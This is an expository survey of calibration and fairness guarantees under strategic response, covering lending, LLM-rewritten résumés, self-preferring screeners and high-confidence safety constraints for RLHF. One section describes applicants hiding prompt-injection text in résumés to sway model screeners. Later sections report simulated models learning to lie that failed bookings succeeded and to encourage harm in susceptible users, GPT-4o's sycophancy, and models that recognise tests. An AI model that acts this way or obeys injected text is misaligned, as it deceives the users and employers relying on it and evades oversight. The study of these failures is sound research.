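The solution is to require smooth calibration, which is slightly weaker than ordinary calibration. It pools nearby forecasts, such as 29.99 and 30.01 percent, which ordinary calibration treats as unrelated. Foster and Hart's *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) proves that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomizing, even if people see each forecast before they act. Suppose people repay only when their forecast is below 50 percent. The forecaster can alternate between 49.9 and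 50 percent. Everyone with the lower forecast repays and everyone with the higher one defaults, so about half repay, which matches the pooled forecast of about 50 percent. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) proves a similar result for a related notion called continuous calibration.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys a family of simple algorithms that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. These algorithms choose each forecast to correct past mistakes, without modeling the future. One of them, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those on people similar to the current person and with similar forecasts. It then looks for a forecast that makes this weighted sum zero. We can picture the errors as a walk with one step per forecast. K29 chooses each forecast so that, whatever the outcome, the next step is at a right angle to the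 line back to the start or angles back toward the start. By Pythagoras's theorem, T steps of length 1 then end at most √T from the start.

### One predictor that stays calibrated

All of these algorithms have to keep learning, but a lender may want a finished predictor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows how to get one. The question behind it goes back to at least 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it false. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that some forecasts remain correct after people react, but they did not show how to find them efficiently.

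*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* defines performative multicalibration with a collection C of tests. A test c(x, p) gives a weight to each combination of features x and forecast p. The predictor passes if, for every test,

| E[ c(x, p) × (y − p) ] | ≤ ε

where the outcome y comes from people who have already reacted to p. For example, a test could give weight 1 to members of group B and 0 to everyone else. Because the average covers the whole population, an ε of 0.02 lets B's average forecast be wrong by 4 percentage points if B is half the population, and by 20 if it is a tenth.

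The lender builds the predictor in three steps:

1. Run an online algorithm for n rounds, forecasting for one new person each time and recording the outcome after that person has reacted.
2. Keep all n versions of the predictor that the algorithm used along the way.
3. For each future person, pick one of these versions at random and use its forecast.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every test is at most

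Regret(n)/n + 4√( (log|C| + log(1/δ)) / n )

Here Regret(n) is the largest total error that any adversary can force the online algorithm to make on any test, and |C| is the number of tests.

The proof first relates the random mixture's expected error to the errors the lender observed, then bounds the observed errors. A person's outcome depends only on their features and forecast, so the mixture's expected error is the average of the n versions' expected errors. The lender observed one outcome from each version. Given everything that happened before, each observed error differs from its expected value only by chance. These differences mostly cancel over many rounds, which gives the square root term. The average of the observed errors is at most Regret(n)/n because the algorithm works against every adversary, including a population that reacts.

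For K29 with 100 tests that change continuously with the forecast, Regret(n) is at most √(100n). After a million rounds, the two terms are 0.010 and 0.011, so with 95 percent confidence every test has an error of at most about 0.021. This error is measured separately for each test, so it can shrink like 1/√n without contradicting the slower rate for summed errors.

The proof never compares how people react to two different forecasts, so it holds however sharply reactions change with the forecast. The retraining results required reactions to change gradually, which excludes common rules such as cutoffs. Suppose a school gives tutors to students whose forecast chance of passing is below 50 percent, and a group of similar students would pass 70 percent of the time with a tutor and 40 percent without one. No single forecast for the group can be right, because a forecast below 50 percent leads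 to a 70 percent pass rate and any other forecast leads to 40 percent. But the school can forecast 49.9 percent for a third of the students and 50 percent for the rest. Half of the whole group then passes, and no test that changes only gradually with the forecast can detect much of an error.

The guarantee holds, but students may still object that a random draw decided which of these similar students got a tutor. Of those with a forecast of 49.9 percent, 70 percent pass, compared with only 40 percent of those with a forecast of 50 percent.

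### Calibrated forecasts that create the inequality

A performatively multicalibrated predictor is also stable, but it need not be optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* gives an example with no features, in which an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A predictor that switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test to within any tolerance. Its average squared error is about 0.25, because it always forecasts roughly 0.5 and the outcome is either 0 or 1. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen 1 percent of the time, for an error of 0.01. The calibrated predictor has about 25 times the lowest possible error and explains none of the variation in outcomes.

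A predictor can be perfectly calibrated for two groups and still create inequality between them. Suppose a borrower's chance of repaying always equals the forecast, perhaps because lenders charge higher interest rates when the forecast is lower, and higher rates cause defaults. If the predictor forecasts a 90 percent chance of repayment for group A and 30 percent for group B, an auditor would find that 90 percent of A and 30 percent of B repay. A forecast of 90 percent for both groups would have been just as well calibrated, and both would have repaid at that rate.

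If the lender approves everyone with a forecast above 60 percent, it approves all of A's good borrowers and none of B's. The gap in true positive rates is then 100 percentage points, even though the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated.

Choosing the most accurate predictor wouldn't solve this, because forecasting 100 percent for A and 0 for B produces no errors, and neither does forecasting 100 percent for both. To choose between them, the lender has to say which outcomes it wants, for instance by rewarding the predictor for repayments as well as accuracy, which raises other problems.

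### What the guarantee leaves open

The result for a single predictor covers reactions that change outcomes, but only if the distribution of features stays fixed. Once the lender stops updating, applicants who learn to change their features can break the guarantee. A lender that keeps running the online algorithm is protected against this, because that algorithm's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the features too.

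Even then, people's own reports determine the groups. Suppose 1,000 salaried workers repay 90 percent of the time and 1,000 gig workers 50 percent of the time. If half of the gig workers say they are salaried, the lender sees 1,500 applicants who report being salaried, of whom 77 percent repay. A forecast of 77 percent is calibrated for this reported group but 13 percentage points too low for the workers who really are salaried.

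The algorithms also need to see every outcome, so they can't learn from rejected applicants. This most affects the groups the lender rejects most often. The basic game assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast, but a loan can take years to repay.

Finally, errors can cancel over time. If a lender forecasts a 50 percent chance of repayment for 1,000 people in group B, and the first 500 all repay while the last 500 all default, its forecasts are calibrated over the whole period. A lender could define groups by date as well as by type of applicant, so that each month gets its own tallies. Adding groups has little effect on the bound on the largest tally, but that bound is weak for a single month, which contains only a small share of the forecasts. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) provides a stronger guarantee, called adaptive calibration. Its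 method keeps the error small over every stretch of rounds, with a bound that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the stretch's length.

### When people forecast the rule

Haghtalab and colleagues developed adaptive calibration to describe the people subject to a decision. In a calibrated Stackelberg game, applicants forecast the lender's rule, choose their best response to that forecast, and afterwards learn what the rule was. The theory assumes that the forecasts are calibrated, but nothing else about how applicants make them.

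Suppose a lender checks some applicants' documents. An applicant who exaggerates their income gains 1 if the lender doesn't check and loses 1 if it does, so they are honest if they think the chance of a check is at least one half. Checks cost money, so the lender would like applicants to be honest without having to check half of them. It might try to confuse them with an irregular pattern of strict and lax months.

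Haghtalab and colleagues prove that such tricks can't work for long. In the months when applicants are honest, they forecast a checking rate of at least one half. Since their forecasts are calibrated, the actual rate in those months must also average at least one half, apart from an error that shrinks over time. The same argument applies to any response, so in the long run the lender can't do better on average than the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could get by announcing its rule to people who believed it. Earlier studies had found that a lender can beat this value against some learners who satisfy only a weaker condition than calibration, such as doing as well in hindsight as the best single action.

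The lender can also reach the Stackelberg value without knowing what applicants want. It tries different rules, keeping each one long enough for applicants' forecasts to become calibrated, and then settles on the best one it has found. To do this, it needs some idea of how long calibration takes. It should also leave a margin for error, for instance by checking 52 percent of applicants so that those who forecast 51 percent are still honest.

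These proofs cover games with a finite number of actions. Haghtalab and colleagues also give a version for continuous choices, but it requires people's responses to change gradually with the rule, which excludes sharp approval thresholds.

The Stackelberg value measures only the lender's payoff. In the earlier example with evenly spread scores, a lender that minds wrongful approvals slightly more than wrongful rejections does best with the threshold of 0.8. That threshold excludes many of group B's qualified members, even if everyone forecasts it perfectly.

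## Applicants who use language models

In most of the results so far, applicants must spend money or effort to change their features, so only some do. A language model can rewrite a résumé in seconds for almost nothing. Applicants don't need to know the employer's rule to use one, but they can't be sure the new version will score higher. Their chances also depend on which model they can afford.

Job seekers commonly use AI. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells résumé tools, cites an October 2026 Workday report in which 84 percent of job seekers said they had used AI in their search. The median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports that unsuitable AI-generated applications sometimes overwhelm employers in New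 Zealand. These figures don't separate people who use AI to polish a letter from people who let an AI agent apply for them.

### What rewriting does to a résumé's score

For *Two Tickets are Better than One* (2025), Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues collected 100 résumés for each job they studied. Fifty came from people in the matching occupation, whom they counted as qualified, and 50 from people in a different one. Eight language models, all from 2024 or earlier, rewrote the résumés under instructions not to add facts. Resume Matcher, an open-source program, then scored every version by how closely its wording matched the job description.

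For a product manager job at DoorDash, the stronger models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) raised the scores of the unqualified résumés to about those of the unaltered qualified ones. For a design job at Google, which requires more specific skills, they mainly raised the scores of the qualified résumés. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral made little difference on average.

Rewriting a résumé could also lower its score. In a larger set of 520 résumés, rewriting with GPT-4o raised the scores of 75 percent, while rewriting with Mixtral raised the scores of only half. Running a résumé through the same model a second time made little difference.

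Calibration is the first guarantee to fail. Suppose 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants used to receive a certain score, so the employer could read it as an 80 percent chance of being qualified. If rewriting brings another 30 unqualified people up to that score, the true chance falls to 50 percent.

### Why unequal access leads to unequal acceptance

Cohen and colleagues divide a résumé's features into fundamental features, which are facts such as skills, degrees and years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary, grammar and layout. In their theory, a language model's rewrite keeps the fundamental features and replaces the style with a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the model. A badly written résumé and a well-written one with the same facts therefore have the same prospects after being rewritten by the same model.

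Applicants submit either their original résumé or a language model's rewrite, whichever scores higher, and the employer accepts everyone who scores at or above a threshold. Groups A and B start with identical résumés and qualifications, but A has the better model in the sense of stochastic dominance. This means that for any résumé and any scorer that rewards better features, A's rewrite is at least as likely as B's to reach any given score. Cohen and colleagues prove that a member of A is then at least as likely to be accepted as a member of B with the same résumé.

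Suppose a qualified applicant's original résumé falls short of the threshold, and a rewrite passes 60 percent of the time with A's model and 20 percent of the time with B's. Two equally qualified people then have chances of acceptance that differ by 40 percentage points. An auditor who checked equal opportunity on the original résumés would have found no gap. The employer can't correct the gap with separate thresholds because it doesn't know which model an applicant used.

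### The two-ticket scheme

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is for the employer to rewrite every submitted résumé with its own model, score both versions and count the higher score. Each applicant thus gets two tickets, and the employer rejects only those who fail with both. For someone whose original résumé falls short,

Pr(accepted) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)

where p is the chance that the applicant's own rewrite passes and h is the chance that the employer's does. If h is 50 percent in the example above, A's chance of acceptance rises from 60 to 80 percent and B's from 20 to 60 percent, which halves the gap to 20 points. We can multiply the two chances of failure because the employer's model overwrites the style again, so its result doesn't depend on what the applicant's model wrote.

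The employer can also repeat the rewriting. After n rewrites, the gap for this applicant is

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − h)ⁿ

Five rewrites shrink the 40-point gap to 1.25 points. Cohen and colleagues prove in general that the outcome stops depending on the group as the number of rewrites, n, grows, provided the employer's model is at least as good as A's. Without that condition, the employer's rewrites might never pass, in which case h would be zero and repeating them would achieve nothing.

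The same condition limits the gap for every applicant. If h is at least p_A, the gap is at most h(1 − h)ⁿ, which never exceeds 25 points with one employer rewrite, or 2 points with 18, whatever the value of h. Under this theory, an employer could therefore promise a 2-point limit without knowing which models applicants use, as long as none is better than its own.

### What the scheme assumes

The theory requires rewrites to contain no false facts. The researchers told the models not to invent any, but checked only some of the rewrites. If a model adds a skill the applicant lacks, the employer's rewrite will preserve it, so the applicant keeps an advantage however many times the employer repeats the rewriting.

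The groups must also be identical apart from access. If B's members have fewer degrees or less experience on paper, the scheme doesn't close that gap.

The scorer has to reward better features, and some language models may not. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés built from 186 job descriptions, in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96 percent of pairs, but many other models did worse, especially when the résumés were similar. When the candidates were equally qualified, models often picked one even though they could abstain.

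Finally, the employer must set its threshold to accept as many qualified people as possible without passing anyone unqualified. Cohen and colleagues show that this threshold stays the same under the two-ticket scheme if the employer's model is no better than A's. But the result for many rewrites holds only if the employer's model is at least as good as A's, so both results apply only when the two models are equally good. With a better model, the employer may have to raise its threshold to keep unqualified people out, and could then reject some qualified people.

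A real employer can't be sure that its threshold keeps out every unqualified applicant, and repeated rewriting magnifies small errors. If an unqualified person has a 1 percent chance of passing with each rewrite, 20 rewrites raise that chance to 18 percent. The formulas also treat each rewrite as independent, but the second rewrite changed little in the experiments, so later ones probably help less than the theory predicts.

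### What the scheme achieved

Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme on the set of 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. They randomly assigned people to group A, which used GPT-4o, or group B, which used a weaker model or none. The employer also used GPT-4o. The table compares ordinary hiring with the two-ticket scheme. The gap is A's true positive rate minus B's.

| Job | B's model | Qualified people accepted, ordinary / two-ticket | Gap in points, ordinary / two-ticket |
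|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | None | 11% / 14% | 10 / 5 |
| Manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% / 11% | 9 / 8 |
| Manager | GPT-4o-mini | 12% / 13% | 4 / 3 |
| Designer | None | 22% / 38% | 27 / 1 |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% / 30% | 15 / 8 |
| Designer | GPT-4o-mini | 33% / 36% | 0 / −1 |

The scheme helped most when B had no model. It met a 2-point limit in two of the six cases, and ordinary hiring met it in one. The employer was trying to avoid false positives, so it accepted few applicants throughout and rejected most qualified people even with the scheme. The best threshold rose slightly, by 0.5 to 1.8 points on the scorer's scale in two related tests, so the assumption of a constant threshold was only approximately true.

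The last row for each job suggests a simpler remedy. When group B used GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, there was little or no gap. Cohen and colleagues warn that the difference between free and paid models could widen again.

### Screeners that prefer their own writing

Resume Matcher compares words, but many employers now screen with language models, which can favor text like their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés people wrote before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new version of the summary at the top of each résumé, based on the rest of the text. Each model then compared its own summary with the original, without the rest of the résumé, and chose which was stronger.

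Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the share of choices that went to the model's own version minus the share that went to the other. After they adjusted for differences in writing quality, self-preference was 67 to 82 points for the five larger models. At 82 points, GPT-4o would choose its own summary over an equally good human one 91 percent of the time. The smallest model showed no such preference. Xu and colleagues also compared three models with human judges, and all three consistently picked their own summaries even when the judges preferred the original.

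The preference was much weaker when models compared their own summaries with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama's, but GPT-4o favored DeepSeek's over its own. With human judgments as the measure of quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, a model shortlisted four of ten résumés, which were five candidates' originals and the model's own versions of the same five. Candidates who used the employer's model were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

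They tried two remedies. The first was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The second was to add two small models and take a majority vote.

| Screening model | Self-preference, no remedy | With instruction | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote looks more effective, but part of the reduction may come from randomness in the added votes. Adding two voters who flipped coins would halve any screener's self-preference, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o, and make the choices less accurate. An employer should therefore check that the panel still picks the better candidates.

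Self-preference can break a guarantee about race or sex when groups use the favored model at different rates. Suppose an employer shortlists 50 percent of qualified people who use its favored model and 40 percent of those who don't. If equal shares of both groups use the model, their true positive rates stay equal. But if 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B use it, the rates are 48 and 44 percent, which violates an equal opportunity guarantee that allows a gap of at most 2 points. An employer that tested its screener only on human-written résumés wouldn't have detected this gap.

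### When everyone uses AI

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) studied newer systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote 50 cover letters, one per candidate, and nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the evaluators saw only the letter, the writers' average scores ranged from 0.53 below the mean to 0.45 above it. When they also saw the résumé, the most favored writer was only 0.12 above the mean, and no model scored its own letters more than 0.22 above its average. These effects are much smaller than those in the study by Xu and colleagues, where models had to choose between two texts, one written by a human, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

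Small differences in score can still change who gets an interview. In the worst combination, the 25 strongest candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, while the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the choice of model. About two more lost theirs because adding a letter changed the rankings, which happened even when everyone used the same model.

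The two models that ran on a laptop did worst overall. Pagan and colleagues take them to represent applicants who can't pay, but such applicants may also have free access to a hosted chatbot. The hosted models had no clear order of quality. GPT-4o-mini ranked second when evaluators saw only the letter, but slightly below average when they also saw the résumé. The theorems about the two-ticket scheme assume that one model is better for every résumé and every reasonable scorer, which these results suggest is often false.

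Most of the preference came from features that an employer could measure. Evaluators ranked letters higher if they closely resembled the job advertisement and, to a lesser extent, if they were easy to read. Once Pagan and colleagues accounted for such features, knowing which model had written a letter added almost nothing. The preferences varied by evaluator, so an employer can compare several before choosing one. However, the candidates hadn't applied for these jobs, and nobody checked the rankings against those of human recruiters.

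The two-ticket scheme might reduce these preferences, because every applicant would get one version in the style of the employer's model. Cohen and colleagues tested the scheme only with the word-matching scorer.

### Hidden instructions

Some applicants go further and add text meant to influence the screening model, sometimes in a form that human readers won't notice. This is a kind of prompt injection, in which a model treats the text it is supposed to evaluate as instructions. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. They varied how many résumés contained injected text and how much experience the candidates had.

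When all candidates were equally qualified and only one used the trick, that candidate tended to move up the ranking. The benefit shrank as more candidates used it and mostly disappeared once most of them did. When candidates differed in experience, the stronger ones usually stayed ahead, but a weaker one sometimes overtook them, particularly near the cutoff. One of the models was considerably more susceptible to the trick than the other.

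Baxi and colleagues describe screening as more resilient when manipulation is widespread. But part of this resilience arises because one candidate can move up a ranking only if another moves down. The average gain is therefore zero when all ten candidates use the trick, however easily it influences the model. An employer that accepts everyone above a fixed score wouldn't have this protection.

The trick breaks individual fairness, because two people with the same qualifications can get different results. It can also break equal opportunity if one group's members are more likely to know about it or more willing to try it. The two-ticket theorems don't cover the trick, since they assume the scorer responds only to qualifications and style. Baxi and colleagues suggest that employers rely less on free-form self-promotion and look more closely at candidates near the cutoff, but they didn't test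 specific defenses.

### When a good letter stops being informative

All of these experiments used résumés or letters that researchers had arranged. The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs and explain in a letter why they suit the work. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes the letter with one click, but only for members on its more expensive plans.

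*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) uses 5.8 million bids to compare workers who gained access to a language model with those who didn't. Access made letters match the job posts more closely, especially for workers whose earlier letters were generic. It also raised the chance of being contacted by an employer by about 5 percent, but this estimate wasn't robust. The kind of unequal access described in the theory therefore had at most a modest effect on whom employers contacted.

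The tool had a clearer effect on the letters' value. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. As a result, people who still wrote careful letters themselves lost some of the benefit.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same site to estimate what would happen if letters revealed nothing about ability. In the simulated market, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. A static guarantee of equal opportunity could still hold if able workers in both of the groups it compares lost out equally, but it would benefit those workers less.

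The effect of language models may depend on the setting. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that they improved weaker applicants' cover letters without getting them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. In an Empiricrafting interview, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make strong and weak applicants harder to tell apart under some conditions and easier under others.

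Employers on Freelancer.com adapted by paying more attention to work history. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score rose by 22 percent after the tool arrived. A fairness certificate based on how employers used to weigh letters wouldn't cover this new way of choosing, which favors established workers over newcomers.

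## Safety guarantees for language models built on the fairness template

A developer that wants to guarantee that its language model is harmless has much the same problem as a lender that wants to guarantee a small gap between groups. Each has fitted a model to a sample of cases and wants to know whether the model will stay within some limit on new ones. Researchers have applied a method for the lender's problem to language models almost unchanged, and it still assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

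### Returning a model only if it passes a test

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues let the user of an algorithm define a measure of bad behavior, g, which is positive when the behavior is unacceptable. An algorithm a, trained on data D, must then satisfy

Pr[ g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ] ≥ 1 − δ

If g is the group gap minus 0.02, this is the lender's static guarantee from the first section. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet such a requirement Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

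1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. On the second part, calculate an upper bound on g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the safety test.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95 percent confidence. In a second task, Seldonian classifiers reliably met each of five definitions of fairness, while two established fairness methods each violated at least one.

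The measure g doesn't have to concern fairness. Thomas and colleagues also adjusted insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, requiring that a new dosing rule not make low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a rule that did. A standard algorithm often returned one, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

### Adding the test to training on human preferences

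Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models follow people's preferences. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Equal scores predict an even split in people's preferences, and a one-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 73 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model.

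A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, scores them separately, with a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness. It maximizes the reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below a limit τ, but it can't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a safety test. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

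1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model to maximize reward under a pessimistic constraint: the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation must be at most τ.
3. Have the trained model answer the n test prompts, and calculate the upper bound: mean cost + t × standard deviation / √n.
4. Return the model if the bound is at most τ, and "no solution found" otherwise.

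The constraint in step 2 is pessimistic because a model tends to look safer on the prompts it trained on than on new ones. The extra margin makes the model more likely to pass the test. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 at 95 percent confidence with a large test set.

Suppose τ is 0 and the model's costs on 1,000 test prompts have a mean of −0.10 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The upper bound is −0.10 + 1.65 × 1.2 / √1,000, or about −0.04, so the model passes.

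Chittepu and colleagues proved that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. It can return an unsafe model only if its upper bound on the average cost is below the true average, which happens at most 5 percent of the time with a valid 95 percent bound. The proof assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is approximately true for large test sets. As printed, the algorithm always compares the bound with zero, so a developer that sets a stricter limit, τ, must first subtract it from every cost.

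The guarantee covers a single run. Suppose a developer trains ten unsafe models, each with a 5 percent chance of passing its own fresh test, and deploys the first that passes. The chance that it deploys an unsafe model is about 40 percent.

### Results on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. In 30 trials with the smallest model and δ set to 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be only about 4 percent, although the trials weren't fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models.

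With the Llama model, the researchers ran one trial at each of five increasingly strict limits, from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met every limit, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12. The researchers also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's reply more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and more harmless in 46 and less harmless in 29.

### When users change their prompts

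The theorem requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection and that once-rare harmful prompts may become common.

Suppose some users of the model above move to prompts on which its mean cost is 1.5, while the mean on all other prompts stays at −0.10. If the new prompts make up a share w of traffic, the average cost is

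−0.10 × (1 − w) + 1.5 × w

This exceeds zero once w is above 6.25 percent. The true threshold could be lower, because −0.10 is only an estimate. If the true mean on the old prompts is −0.04, the constraint fails once w is above about 2.6 percent. The total variation bound from earlier could allow for such a shift only if the costs had a known maximum.

A model can also cause the shift itself. If people learn that it answers requests other models refuse, they may send it more of those requests. The prompts then follow a distribution map, as applicants do when they react to a lender's rule.

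### When the cost model is wrong

The theorem limits the cost model's scores, which may not match real harm. The cost model learns from comparisons between two replies to the same prompt, so training determines only the differences between their scores. Adding 0.2 to every cost would not change any predicted comparison, but it would raise the mean cost of the model in the example to 0.10, and the model would fail. Safe RLHF's training includes extra terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its training does not tie a cost of zero to any particular level of harm.

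HC-RLHF also uses the same cost model for training and for the safety test. If the cost model underestimates the harm of some kind of reply, training can make such replies more common, and the test will underestimate their harm too.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows how strongly training can amplify a scoring error. Training penalizes departures from the original model, with a weight λ. The best model under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(score / λ). If one kind of reply scores 1 point too high, its odds against a correctly scored reply are about 7 times too high when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 times too high when λ is 0.1. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem, except for errors they all share. A developer could also have people label the test replies, so that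 the test doesn't repeat the cost model's mistakes.

Even with accurate scores, an average can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose 99 percent of a model's replies have a harm score of −1 and the other 1 percent have a score of 50. The mean is −0.49. With 1,000 test prompts, the upper bound on the mean would typically be about −0.2, so the model would pass.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the full range of the new model's costs with the original model's. The method ranks each model's replies from least to most costly, adds up the improvements at every rank, and requires the total to reach a minimum. In their experiments, this made replies less harmful than Safe RLHF did. But the total subtracts nothing for ranks that got worse. If the original model's replies all had a cost of 0, the model above would score 0.99 for its improved replies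 and lose nothing for the 1 percent that became much more harmful. The developer can fix this by giving the most costly replies most of the weight.

### When training continues after the test

A certificate applies to one trained model, but developers often keep training it after release. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a simplified agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. The agent learns to choose each option about as often as its environment has rewarded that option.

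Suppose the agent was rewarded for following the rule in 900 of its first 1,000 experiences, so it breaks the rule 10 percent of the time. After another 125 experiences that reward only the task, it breaks the rule 20 percent of the time, and after 800 in total it does so half the time. With ten times as much earlier experience, the same changes would take ten times as many new experiences. An agent that forgets old experience would change sooner. Brennan and colleagues tested these ideas only on small neural networks, so the results don't show how quickly a deployed language model would change.

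Even if the model is not trained further, the guarantee assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test, which may not be true of models that recognize when they are being tested.

### When users' ratings become training data

Many chatbots let users rate replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. A developer that trains on these ratings creates a retraining loop, because users' ratings of one model's replies shape the next model. A reply can get a better rating by helping the user or by misleading them.

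In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talked to users played by other language models. They retrained it on the users' ratings and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from making the trip.

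In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their behavior, while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible.

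A guarantee on average cost can hold despite this kind of targeting. Suppose the mean cost is −0.10 for 98 percent of users and 2 for the other 2 percent, so the overall mean is about −0.06. With the same standard deviation as before and 4,000 test prompts, the number Chittepu and colleagues reserved in one experiment, the upper bound is about −0.03 and the model passes. The Seldonian framework allows several limits at once, so the developer could add one for the susceptible users, much as a lender tests each group. But the developer would have to identify those users first, and a random sample of 4,000 users would include only about 80 of them.

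Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. The researchers also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

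These results depend on how the simulated users gave their ratings, but something similar happened with real users in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training this version. The company's own tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

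In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later suggested that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. The trial measured whether users liked the model, so it was unlikely to detect a fault that users like.

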